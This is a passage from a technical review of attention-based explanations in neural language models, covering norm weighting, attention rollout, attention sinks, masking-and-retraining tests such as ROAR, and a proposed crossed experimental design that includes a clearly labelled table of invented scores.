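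Raw weights can also mislead because a large weight contributes almost nothing when the vector it applies to is very short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) addresses this with norm weighting, which multiplies each weight by the length of its vector to give ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

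It does not remove the ambiguity that effective attention removes. In the example with the vectors 4, 2 and 0, it gives (0.8, 1.2, 0) for the first set of weights and (1.6, 0.4, 0) for the second, so the top position still changes although the output doesn't. It also ignores direction, even though two long vectors can cancel each other, or a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use. Like effective attention, it assigns a contribution to a position without tracing that contribution to the input words.

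Attention rollout does attempt to trace weights back to the words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposed it together with a more expensive method that treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes. A common version of rollout, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix Ā and allows for the residual connection by giving it half the weight:

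Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself. Multiplying the matrices Â of all the layers estimates how much each input contributes to each final position.

Suppose a text has two words, "dull" and "film". In the first layer, "film" attends only to "dull", and in the second, each word attends only to itself. A heatmap of the second layer would attribute the final hidden state at "film" entirely to "film". Rollout attributes it equally to both words, because half of the hidden state at "film" after the first layer came from "dull".

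The equal split is an assumption. Under it, the share that arrives through the residual connections alone in a 12-layer model is 0.5¹² = 0.02 per cent. If each residual connection kept 90 per cent, the share would be 28 per cent. Averaging the heads treats them as equally important, and the calculation leaves out the vectors f(xⱼ) and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly limits its claims to the propagation that rollout describes, which differs from what happens to the hidden states. Rollout gives the same result for every class, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against an answer.

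### Attention sinks

Large weights often fall on positions that contribute little or no content. In many heads of a language model, most positions give nearly all their weight to the first token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, even when a head has no useful information to contribute. If the weight goes to a position where f(xⱼ) is close to zero, the head has almost no effect on the hidden states.

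Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions they checked in pre-trained language models, a head has zero output if and only if it is a sink of this kind. They also considered heads in which each position attends only to itself, which likewise prevents communication between positions. Over a wide range of conditions, sinks require smaller parameters than these heads. Training penalises large parameters, which may explain why sinks are more common.

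Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that some sinks do contribute content. They studied image transformers and, in one called DINOv2-G, found two kinds of sink, which look alike in a heatmap. Some sinks had vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, so the heads that attended to them did almost nothing. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same information to every position.

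They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final hidden states. Setting a silent sink's vector to zero made little difference, as expected. But giving it an ordinary vector, or removing the attention to it, disrupted the hidden states.

This matters for any experiment that moves attention weights. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to a sink whose vector is zero and divides the remaining 0.05 among the other positions. If a researcher removes the sink's weight and rescales the rest to add up to one, the other weights grow 20-fold. A head that contributed almost nothing now contributes substantially, and the prediction may change a lot. In a removal test like Serrano and Smith's, the sink would seem to be the most important position in the text, although its content was irrelevant.

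Shuffling has the same effect, because it moves the 0.95 weight to an ordinary word. This could explain some of the damage that Vashishth and colleagues caused in BERT, which also gives a lot of weight to special tokens. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from the loss of useful weights. In a transformer, shuffling can have a large effect even though the most heavily weighted position contributed nothing, whereas the worry with a BiLSTM was that shuffling might have little effect even though the words mattered.

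Effective attention and norm weighting both discount a silent sink because its vector is short, but rollout counts its weight in full. For sinks that distribute content, none of the three methods is enough to show which words mattered, because the sink's vector may combine information from much of the input.

Sinks can also distort simple measurements. When Dangal and Shakya measured how attention declines with distance in language models, they found a spike at exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight there was 3.7 times the average at five tokens. Their sampling had sometimes placed the first token of the text at that distance, so they excluded it.

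### Can attention pick better words than chance?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters by changing the text instead of the weights. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention scores, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

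Here s is the model's score for its answer given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so chance would give about 50 per cent. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent, and count anything over 55 per cent as positive evidence.

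They removed text in two ways. The first deletes the other tokens, which leaves a short, unnatural text. The second replaces them with tokens from other examples, avoiding words that indicate a label. In their illustration, attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a description of a film. Retention is 0.79 and the win rate is 92 per cent with deletion, but they fall to 0.39 and 68 per cent with replacement.

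The table summarises the win rates of attention when the other tokens are deleted. The means are calculated from the results for the individual models.

| Dataset | Mean win rate over seven models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 57% | 45% and 68% |
| IMDB | 69% | 44% and 95% |
| e-SNLI | 73% | 64% and 86% |
| AG News | 56% | 48% and 71% |

Attention beat chance more often than not on every dataset, but only narrowly on SST-2 and AG News. It fell below 50 per cent in four of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 14 for gradients. This casts doubt on using agreement with gradients as a test of attention, though these models are very different from the BiLSTMs of 2019.

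Switching the removal method between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55 per cent line. The largest difference was for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention won 86.4 per cent of comparisons under deletion and 42.6 per cent under replacement. For Qwen on the same dataset, the two methods gave 77.3 and 77.5 per cent. On IMDB, replacement gave most models higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it badly. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

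The random selections control for the damage that removal does to any text, which earlier deletion tests often failed to do. However, they do not control for whether the dataset requires attention. A random fifth of a long review may contain enough praise or complaint to preserve the prediction, leaving even a faithful explanation little room to do better. A win rate near 50 per cent on an easy dataset could therefore mean that the attention scores are uninformative or that the text is redundant.

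The random selections do not control for mixing either. If a heavily weighted position contains information from a word outside the selected 20 per cent, removing that word also removes the information. A low win rate is then a good reason not to read the weights as word importance, but it doesn't show that the weights misrepresent which hidden states the model used. Testing that would require changing the hidden states as well as the words.

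Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with how closely the selected words matched those people had marked on e-SNLI. In three models the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value, so heatmaps that agreed more with human judgement were no more likely to pass their test.

### Does behaviour follow when attention moves?

Dangal and Shakya intervened on the weights directly by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every layer and head. With a constant of 2, the average weight on these positions at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (a reported increase of 16 per cent) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24 per cent). The intervention therefore moved only about 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of a position's total weight to each such token. This change is surprisingly small, because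 adding 2 to a score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the addition.

Checking that the weights had moved was still useful, because otherwise an unchanged output might mean only that the intervention had failed. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.82 points at a distance of 15 tokens and got worse by 1.53 at 40, with almost no net change over all distances. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but it was tested with only two random seeds. Nobody checked whether the weights had moved at the longer distances, where the absence of a benefit matters most.

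The experiment has no baseline with uniform attention weights, so it does not test whether the dataset requires attention. It also does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the hidden states. Dangal and Shakya argue that their intervention raises attention to hidden states that are already fixed, but they changed every layer at once, and changing attention in the first layer also changes the hidden states that the second layer receives. A null result could therefore come from two effects that cancel out.

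As further evidence for the role of hidden states, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, and random content words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a comma provides a new position in which the model can collect information. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so the smaller drop may come from where the commas were placed.

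They also asked whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are worse at finding a name among four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, GPT-2 ranked the right name first in 10 per cent of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent and OPT-1.3B in 84 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent. They conclude that the decline in attention does not predict retrieval. Yet attention declines fastest in GPT-2 and slowest in OPT-1.3B, so among these three models, faster decline does go with worse retrieval. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other two, which could explain its low score.

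The results within each of the larger models fit their conclusion better. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, retrieval rose from 35.5 to 58.5 per cent as the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, although average attention was far lower at 80. The longer distance also put more text between the right fact and a competing one, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

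## How should an experiment control for both the dataset and the encoder?

Either the dataset or the encoder can make attention weights look unimportant, and an experiment that varies only one of them cannot show how much the other contributed. A crossed design varies both by pairing a contextual and a non-contextual encoder with each of two tasks, one that needs selection and one that doesn't, which gives four kinds of model to compare.

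### Two tasks from one set of inputs

The two tasks should differ in their need for selection and in little else. The lists of key-value pairs in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* could serve for both. In the lookup task, the model gives the value paired with the key in the query. In a majority task on the same lists, it would ignore the query and give the more common value. The values are +1 and −1, so the sign of their plain average is the right answer. The paper tested majority separately on strings of bits, and small transformers learned it and solved strings longer than those in their training data. Lists with equal numbers of both values have no majority, so the researcher would leave them out of both tasks.

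The non-contextual encoder could be an MLP that processes each pair separately, and the contextual one a BiLSTM that runs over the whole list. The BiLSTM must not receive the query, or it could do the lookup before the attention layer. All four models should have the same classifier, an MLP that receives the weighted average and the query. They should also have the same number of training lists and the same number of hyperparameter trials. Identical hyperparameters would be less fair, since settings that suit a BiLSTM may not suit an MLP. Retraining each model with uniform attention weights then checks that, with either encoder, the lookup task requires selection and the majority task does not.

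To measure the outcome, the researcher could flip the value in the most heavily weighted pair, rerun the whole model and record the total variation distance between the two predictions. Subtracting the average distance produced by flipping a randomly chosen pair gives a score for how much more the highlighted input matters than the others. This tests the usual reading of a heatmap because it changes the input rather than the hidden state. The scores in this table are invented.

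| Invented scores | Non-contextual encoder | Contextual encoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup (needs selection) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| Majority (does not) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | |

The main effect of the task is 0.475 − 0.075 = 0.40, and the main effect of the encoder is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. But the contextual encoder lowers the score by 0.25 on lookup and by only 0.05 on majority, so the interaction is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

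An interaction like this would mean that mixing matters mostly when there is one input to find. The BiLSTM may put its largest weight next to the matching pair, on a hidden state that also contains the matching value. Flipping the value at the position with the largest weight then changes little. In the majority task every value counts equally, so the pair with the largest weight can hardly matter more than the rest with any encoder. A researcher comparing encoders only on the majority task would find a difference of 0.05 and might conclude that mixing is harmless.

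Scores of 0.50 for both lookup models and 0.10 for both majority models would suggest that only the dataset affects the score, and better datasets would be enough to fix the problem. Scores of 0.50 with the non-contextual encoder and 0.20 with the contextual one, on both tasks, would suggest that only the encoder affects it. The worst result for attention as explanation would be a low score on lookup with the non-contextual encoder, provided that the model was accurate and its uniform baseline failed. Neither confounder could explain that score, which would mean that the model finds the right value without giving it the largest weight.

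### Why fixing one confounder is not enough

Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, Nguyen and colleagues doubt that an attention layer explains anything if it can be replaced. Excluding datasets on which attention doesn't help removes the majority row from the invented table, but the lookup scores are still 0.60 and 0.35, so the encoder's effect remains. A researcher who used only BiLSTMs would see 0.35 and couldn't tell that attention does much better over an encoder that keeps the inputs separate.

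Changing only the encoder causes a different problem, because some tasks are impossible without context. If the keys and values were separate words, attention could find the right key with a word-by-word encoder, but nothing would connect that key to the value at the next position. Jain and Wallace's word-by-word encoder did much worse than their BiLSTM on question answering, perhaps for a similar reason.

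The encoder can also change how much a dataset needs attention. On Diabetes, learned weights improved Wiegreffe and Pinter's MLP more than four times as much as their BiLSTM, while on IMDB the two gains were nearly equal. Comparing encoders on Diabetes therefore also means comparing a model that gains a little from attention with one that depends on it heavily. For this reason, the uniform baseline belongs in all four cells, and it helps to compare the scores on examples that both models classify correctly.

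A convolutional encoder would allow a more gradual comparison. It is non-contextual with a window of one word, and widening the window to three, five or more words mixes in information from neighbouring words while most of the architecture stays the same.

A crossed design also needs an outcome that does not vary with the task and the architecture for reasons unrelated to attention. Agreement with gradient-based methods does not meet this requirement. Neely and colleagues compared several such methods on two architectures and two types of task, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which should give similar rankings because both compare a real input with a neutral one. In the BiLSTM, Kendall's τ between these two methods was 0.73 on IMDB but 0.25 on SNLI. In DistilBERT, it was 0.14 on IMDB and 0.10 on SNLI. Their agreement therefore depended on the task, the encoder and the interaction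 between them, although neither method uses attention weights to measure importance. Attention's agreement with integrated gradients varied much less, between 0.16 and 0.26 in the same four combinations.

### Tasks with a known relevant part

Researchers who construct the data know which part of each input is relevant, so they can compare attention weights with that part instead of with the gradient. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) does this with inputs made of several segments. One segment, the foreground, comes from a distribution that depends on the label, while the background segments come from one that doesn't. The model never receives the foreground segment's position. It scores each segment separately, averages the segments with softmax weights and classifies the average. The outcome, here called correct focus, is the share of inputs in which the foreground segment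 gets the highest score.

The paper gives three small examples with 200 training inputs of nine segments each. All three models reached 100 per cent accuracy, but correct focus was only about 67 to 70 per cent:

- With three classes, attention favoured the foreground segment for two of them and background segments for the third. The classifier learned that an average resembling the background meant the third class. A linear model with perfect accuracy and perfect focus existed, but training did not find it.
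- In another example, the scoring function was too simple to separate foreground from background. The classifier compensated for its mistakes.
- With six classes and a more powerful classifier, the model could recognise the class from a plain average. The classifier learned to do this before attention had learned to select, and for three classes attention ended up favouring the background.

The encoder cannot have caused these failures, because no segment influences another before the averaging. The six-class example isolates the dataset's effect, since uniform weights would have been enough. The three-class example shows that attention can also fail through training alone.

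A larger experiment used mosaics of nine photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, which the model had to classify, and the other eight showed other kinds of object. The table gives means over three runs, in per cent, for models that average the photographs themselves. Choosing a photograph at random would give 11 per cent correct focus.

| How the model computes its weights | Accuracy | Correct focus |
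|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8 | 80.0 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| Spherical softmax (squared scores, rescaled) | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| Hard attention (uses one photograph) | 92.1 | 87.6 |

With softmax, the focus was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the mosaics, but the model misclassified only 5 per cent. It therefore classified at least three-quarters of the wrongly focused mosaics correctly, whereas guessing would get a third right. Correct focus is a strict measure because it considers only the largest weight. The relevant photograph may often have had the second-largest, since about four photographs per mosaic had weights above 0.01.

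Softmax and sparsemax have almost the same accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in focus. But the advantage of sparsemax depends on what the model averages. When the model averaged features from its sixth layer instead of the photographs, softmax reached 86.2 per cent correct focus and sparsemax 85.5. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a similar setting with one relevant token, where two variants of softmax also concentrated on that token more than standard softmax did.

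These tasks show which part of the input determines the right answer, but a model does not always use that part. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes this point about real images, where a classifier may recognise a bird from its background. The paper therefore places coloured shapes on crowded scenes, so that the background does not help the classifier. In the six-class example above, however, the plain average did contain enough information. A heatmap that fails to mark the foreground may therefore describe the model correctly, even if it is a poor guide to the data. Replacing the foreground segment and measuring how much the prediction changes would help show whether the model uses it.

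The 2022 experiments cover only non-contextual encoders. Running a BiLSTM over the segments before the attention layer would add the contextual half of the crossed design, and the largest weight might then move to a neighbour of the relevant segment.

### Masking words and retraining

Constructed tasks do not show how attention behaves on ordinary datasets. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) propose a test that needs neither a known answer nor agreement with another measure. They build on ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues developed for images. If certain words are important, a model trained without them should do worse than a model trained without randomly chosen words.

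Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the researcher masks "great" everywhere and retrains, the new model can still use "liked". The score stays high even if the original weights were right about "great". Madsen and colleagues therefore repeat the whole process:

1. Train a model and compute the attention weights for every text in the dataset.
2. Replace the top 10 per cent of words in each text with a mask symbol, which keeps the length the same.
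3. Train a new model on the masked texts and compute its attention weights.
4. Mask another 10 per cent, keep the earlier masks, and continue until every word is masked.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words and compare the two performance curves.

In the example, the model trained without "great" should give "liked" a large weight, so the next round removes it.

The summary score is the area between the random curve and the attention curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. If random masking left a model 30 points above its fully masked performance at every step and attention-based masking left it 15 points above, the score would be 50 per cent. A score of zero means attention picks words no better than chance.

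The table gives the scores for BiLSTM models with additive attention, using five seeds. The last column shows the best of three gradient-based measures: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Attention score (%) | 95% interval | Best gradient-based score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 0.8 to 15.5 | 4.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.1 | 37.8 |
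| IMDB | 29.8 | 26.4 to 34.8 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 33.0 to 39.5 | 18.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 53.5 to 73.0 | 57.4 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 57.3 to 75.7 | 71.2 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 67.3 to 80.3 | 66.7 |
| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 69.6 to 87.3 | 73.0 |

Attention beats random masking on every dataset, though only narrowly on Anemia. The procedure masks words, while the weights apply to a BiLSTM's hidden states, each of which mixes information from several words. This mixing has evidently not removed the connection between a weight and its word. But the test covers attention with only one encoder, because Madsen and colleagues did not reduce the attention weights of their other model, the transformer RoBERTa, to a single set. Repeating the test with an encoder that processes each word separately would show how much mixing lowers the scores.

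Scores are high on bAbI and Diabetes and low on SST, which fits the idea that attention is more informative where the task needs selection. Anemia fits less well, because attention improved F1 there more than it did on IMDB. Redundancy may be one reason. The Anemia records have about 2,270 words, so each round masks about 227 at once, and the remaining words may still reveal the type of anemia. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that masking more than one word per step may leave some redundancy.

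### What retraining measures

Every point on these curves comes from a newly trained model, so the score depends on how well the remaining words predict the label as well as on what the original model used. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference between what a model has learned and the information in its data. A model may ignore some informative features because others suffice. A model retrained without those others can use the ignored features instead, which makes a correct explanation look wrong.

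The gap can also raise an explanation's score. Suppose attention puts large weights on words that predict the label, but the final layer barely responds to their hidden states. Masking those words will harm the retrained models, so attention will score well even though the original model hardly used the words. This test, like the one that freezes attention weights in an MLP, therefore shows most directly whether the weights fall on informative words.

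Cai and colleagues also identify a problem with measures that can be negative. If the researcher masks the highest-scoring features first, features with strongly negative scores remain, and retrained models can learn a lot from them. Attention weights are never negative, and the plain gradient in Madsen and colleagues' comparison is a length, so neither has this problem. The other two measures can give features negative scores, and their results on SNLI were −10.7 and −13.9 per cent. Part of attention's advantage there may come from the order of masking. The effect is not universal, because integrated gradients reached 56.7 per cent on SNLI with RoBERTa.

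The masks can reveal the label too. If an importance measure marks "bad" as important only in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews. The reviews that still contain "bad" are then all positive, and the retrained model can learn this. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same leak in images, where a model learns the class from the mask. Attention weights may reflect the model's prediction, which is usually right, so they may leak the label even though they do not use it directly. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks raise the retrained model's performance, so they can only make a measure look worse than it is.

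One alternative is to keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. Cai and colleagues prefer this because it tests only whether the explanation found useful features, not whether it found all of them. For attention, however, this method reverses the direction of the leak. Weights that encode the label through uninformative words would score very well, because those words are kept.

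Cai and colleagues also propose freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the final layer on the reduced inputs. This stays closer to the original model and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that full retraining at every masking level has restricted these tests to small experiments. With ten levels and five seeds, testing one measure on one dataset takes 50 training runs.

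Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by teaching the model to handle masked texts during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They can then apply the recursive procedure directly to that model. They also test statistically whether the masked texts still produce activations similar to those the model normally produces. The results describe one particular model, but the method requires that its developer trained it this way.

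### What a paper should report

Accuracy can vary widely between random seeds. Madsen and colleagues' BiLSTM averaged 68 per cent on the bAbI task with two facts, with an interval from about 49 to 77 per cent over five seeds. Jain and Wallace had reported 48 per cent for the same architecture. Seed noise is a bigger problem in a crossed design, because the interaction combines the noise of all four cells. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, five seeds per cell give a standard error of about 0.02 for the encoder's main effect and about 0.045 for the interaction. The invented interaction of 0.20 would be clear, but one of 0.05 would not.

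Papers should report how retrained and test-time substitution each change predicted probabilities and accuracy for every combination of task and encoder.

Neely and colleagues fully describe how the query reaches the classifier in their model. Their BiLSTM applies attention to each text separately, and the classifier receives both weighted averages, their absolute difference and their element-wise product. Uniform weights therefore leave both texts available to the classifier.

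In contrast, Madsen and colleagues' equations give the classifier only the weighted average of the first text. Yet their SNLI model still scores 67 per cent when every word of that text is masked, against 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label. They attribute this to the second text, which predicts the label well by itself. Either the second text has a direct path to the classifier that the equations omit, or it affects the classifier through the attention weights. The weights can still vary when every word is masked, because a BiLSTM's hidden states differ by position. Masking can lower the model's score by only 11 points, from 78 to 67, so attention's 36.5 per cent on SNLI is a share of that small range.

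**A measure of mixing.** Conicity does not show where the information in the hidden states came from. A more direct measure would change word t, hold the attention weights fixed and record the change Δaₛ in the evidence at every position s. The share of the effect that passes through the word's own position is

αₜ|Δaₜ| / Σₛ αₛ|Δaₛ|

A non-contextual encoder always gives 100 per cent. In the invented review "the film was dull", if all the evidence came from "dull", the share for that word would be 2.10 / 2.88, or 73 per cent.

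A paper should say whether its conclusion is about words or hidden states, and whether it applies to one trained model or a type of model. Recursive masking with retraining supports claims about an architecture on a dataset, while shuffling weights supports claims about the hidden states of one model. Neither result supports a claim as broad as "attention is faithful on bAbI." Madsen and colleagues' experiment can support the narrower claim that, in BiLSTMs trained on bAbI, words with large attention weights carry more information about the answer than random words.
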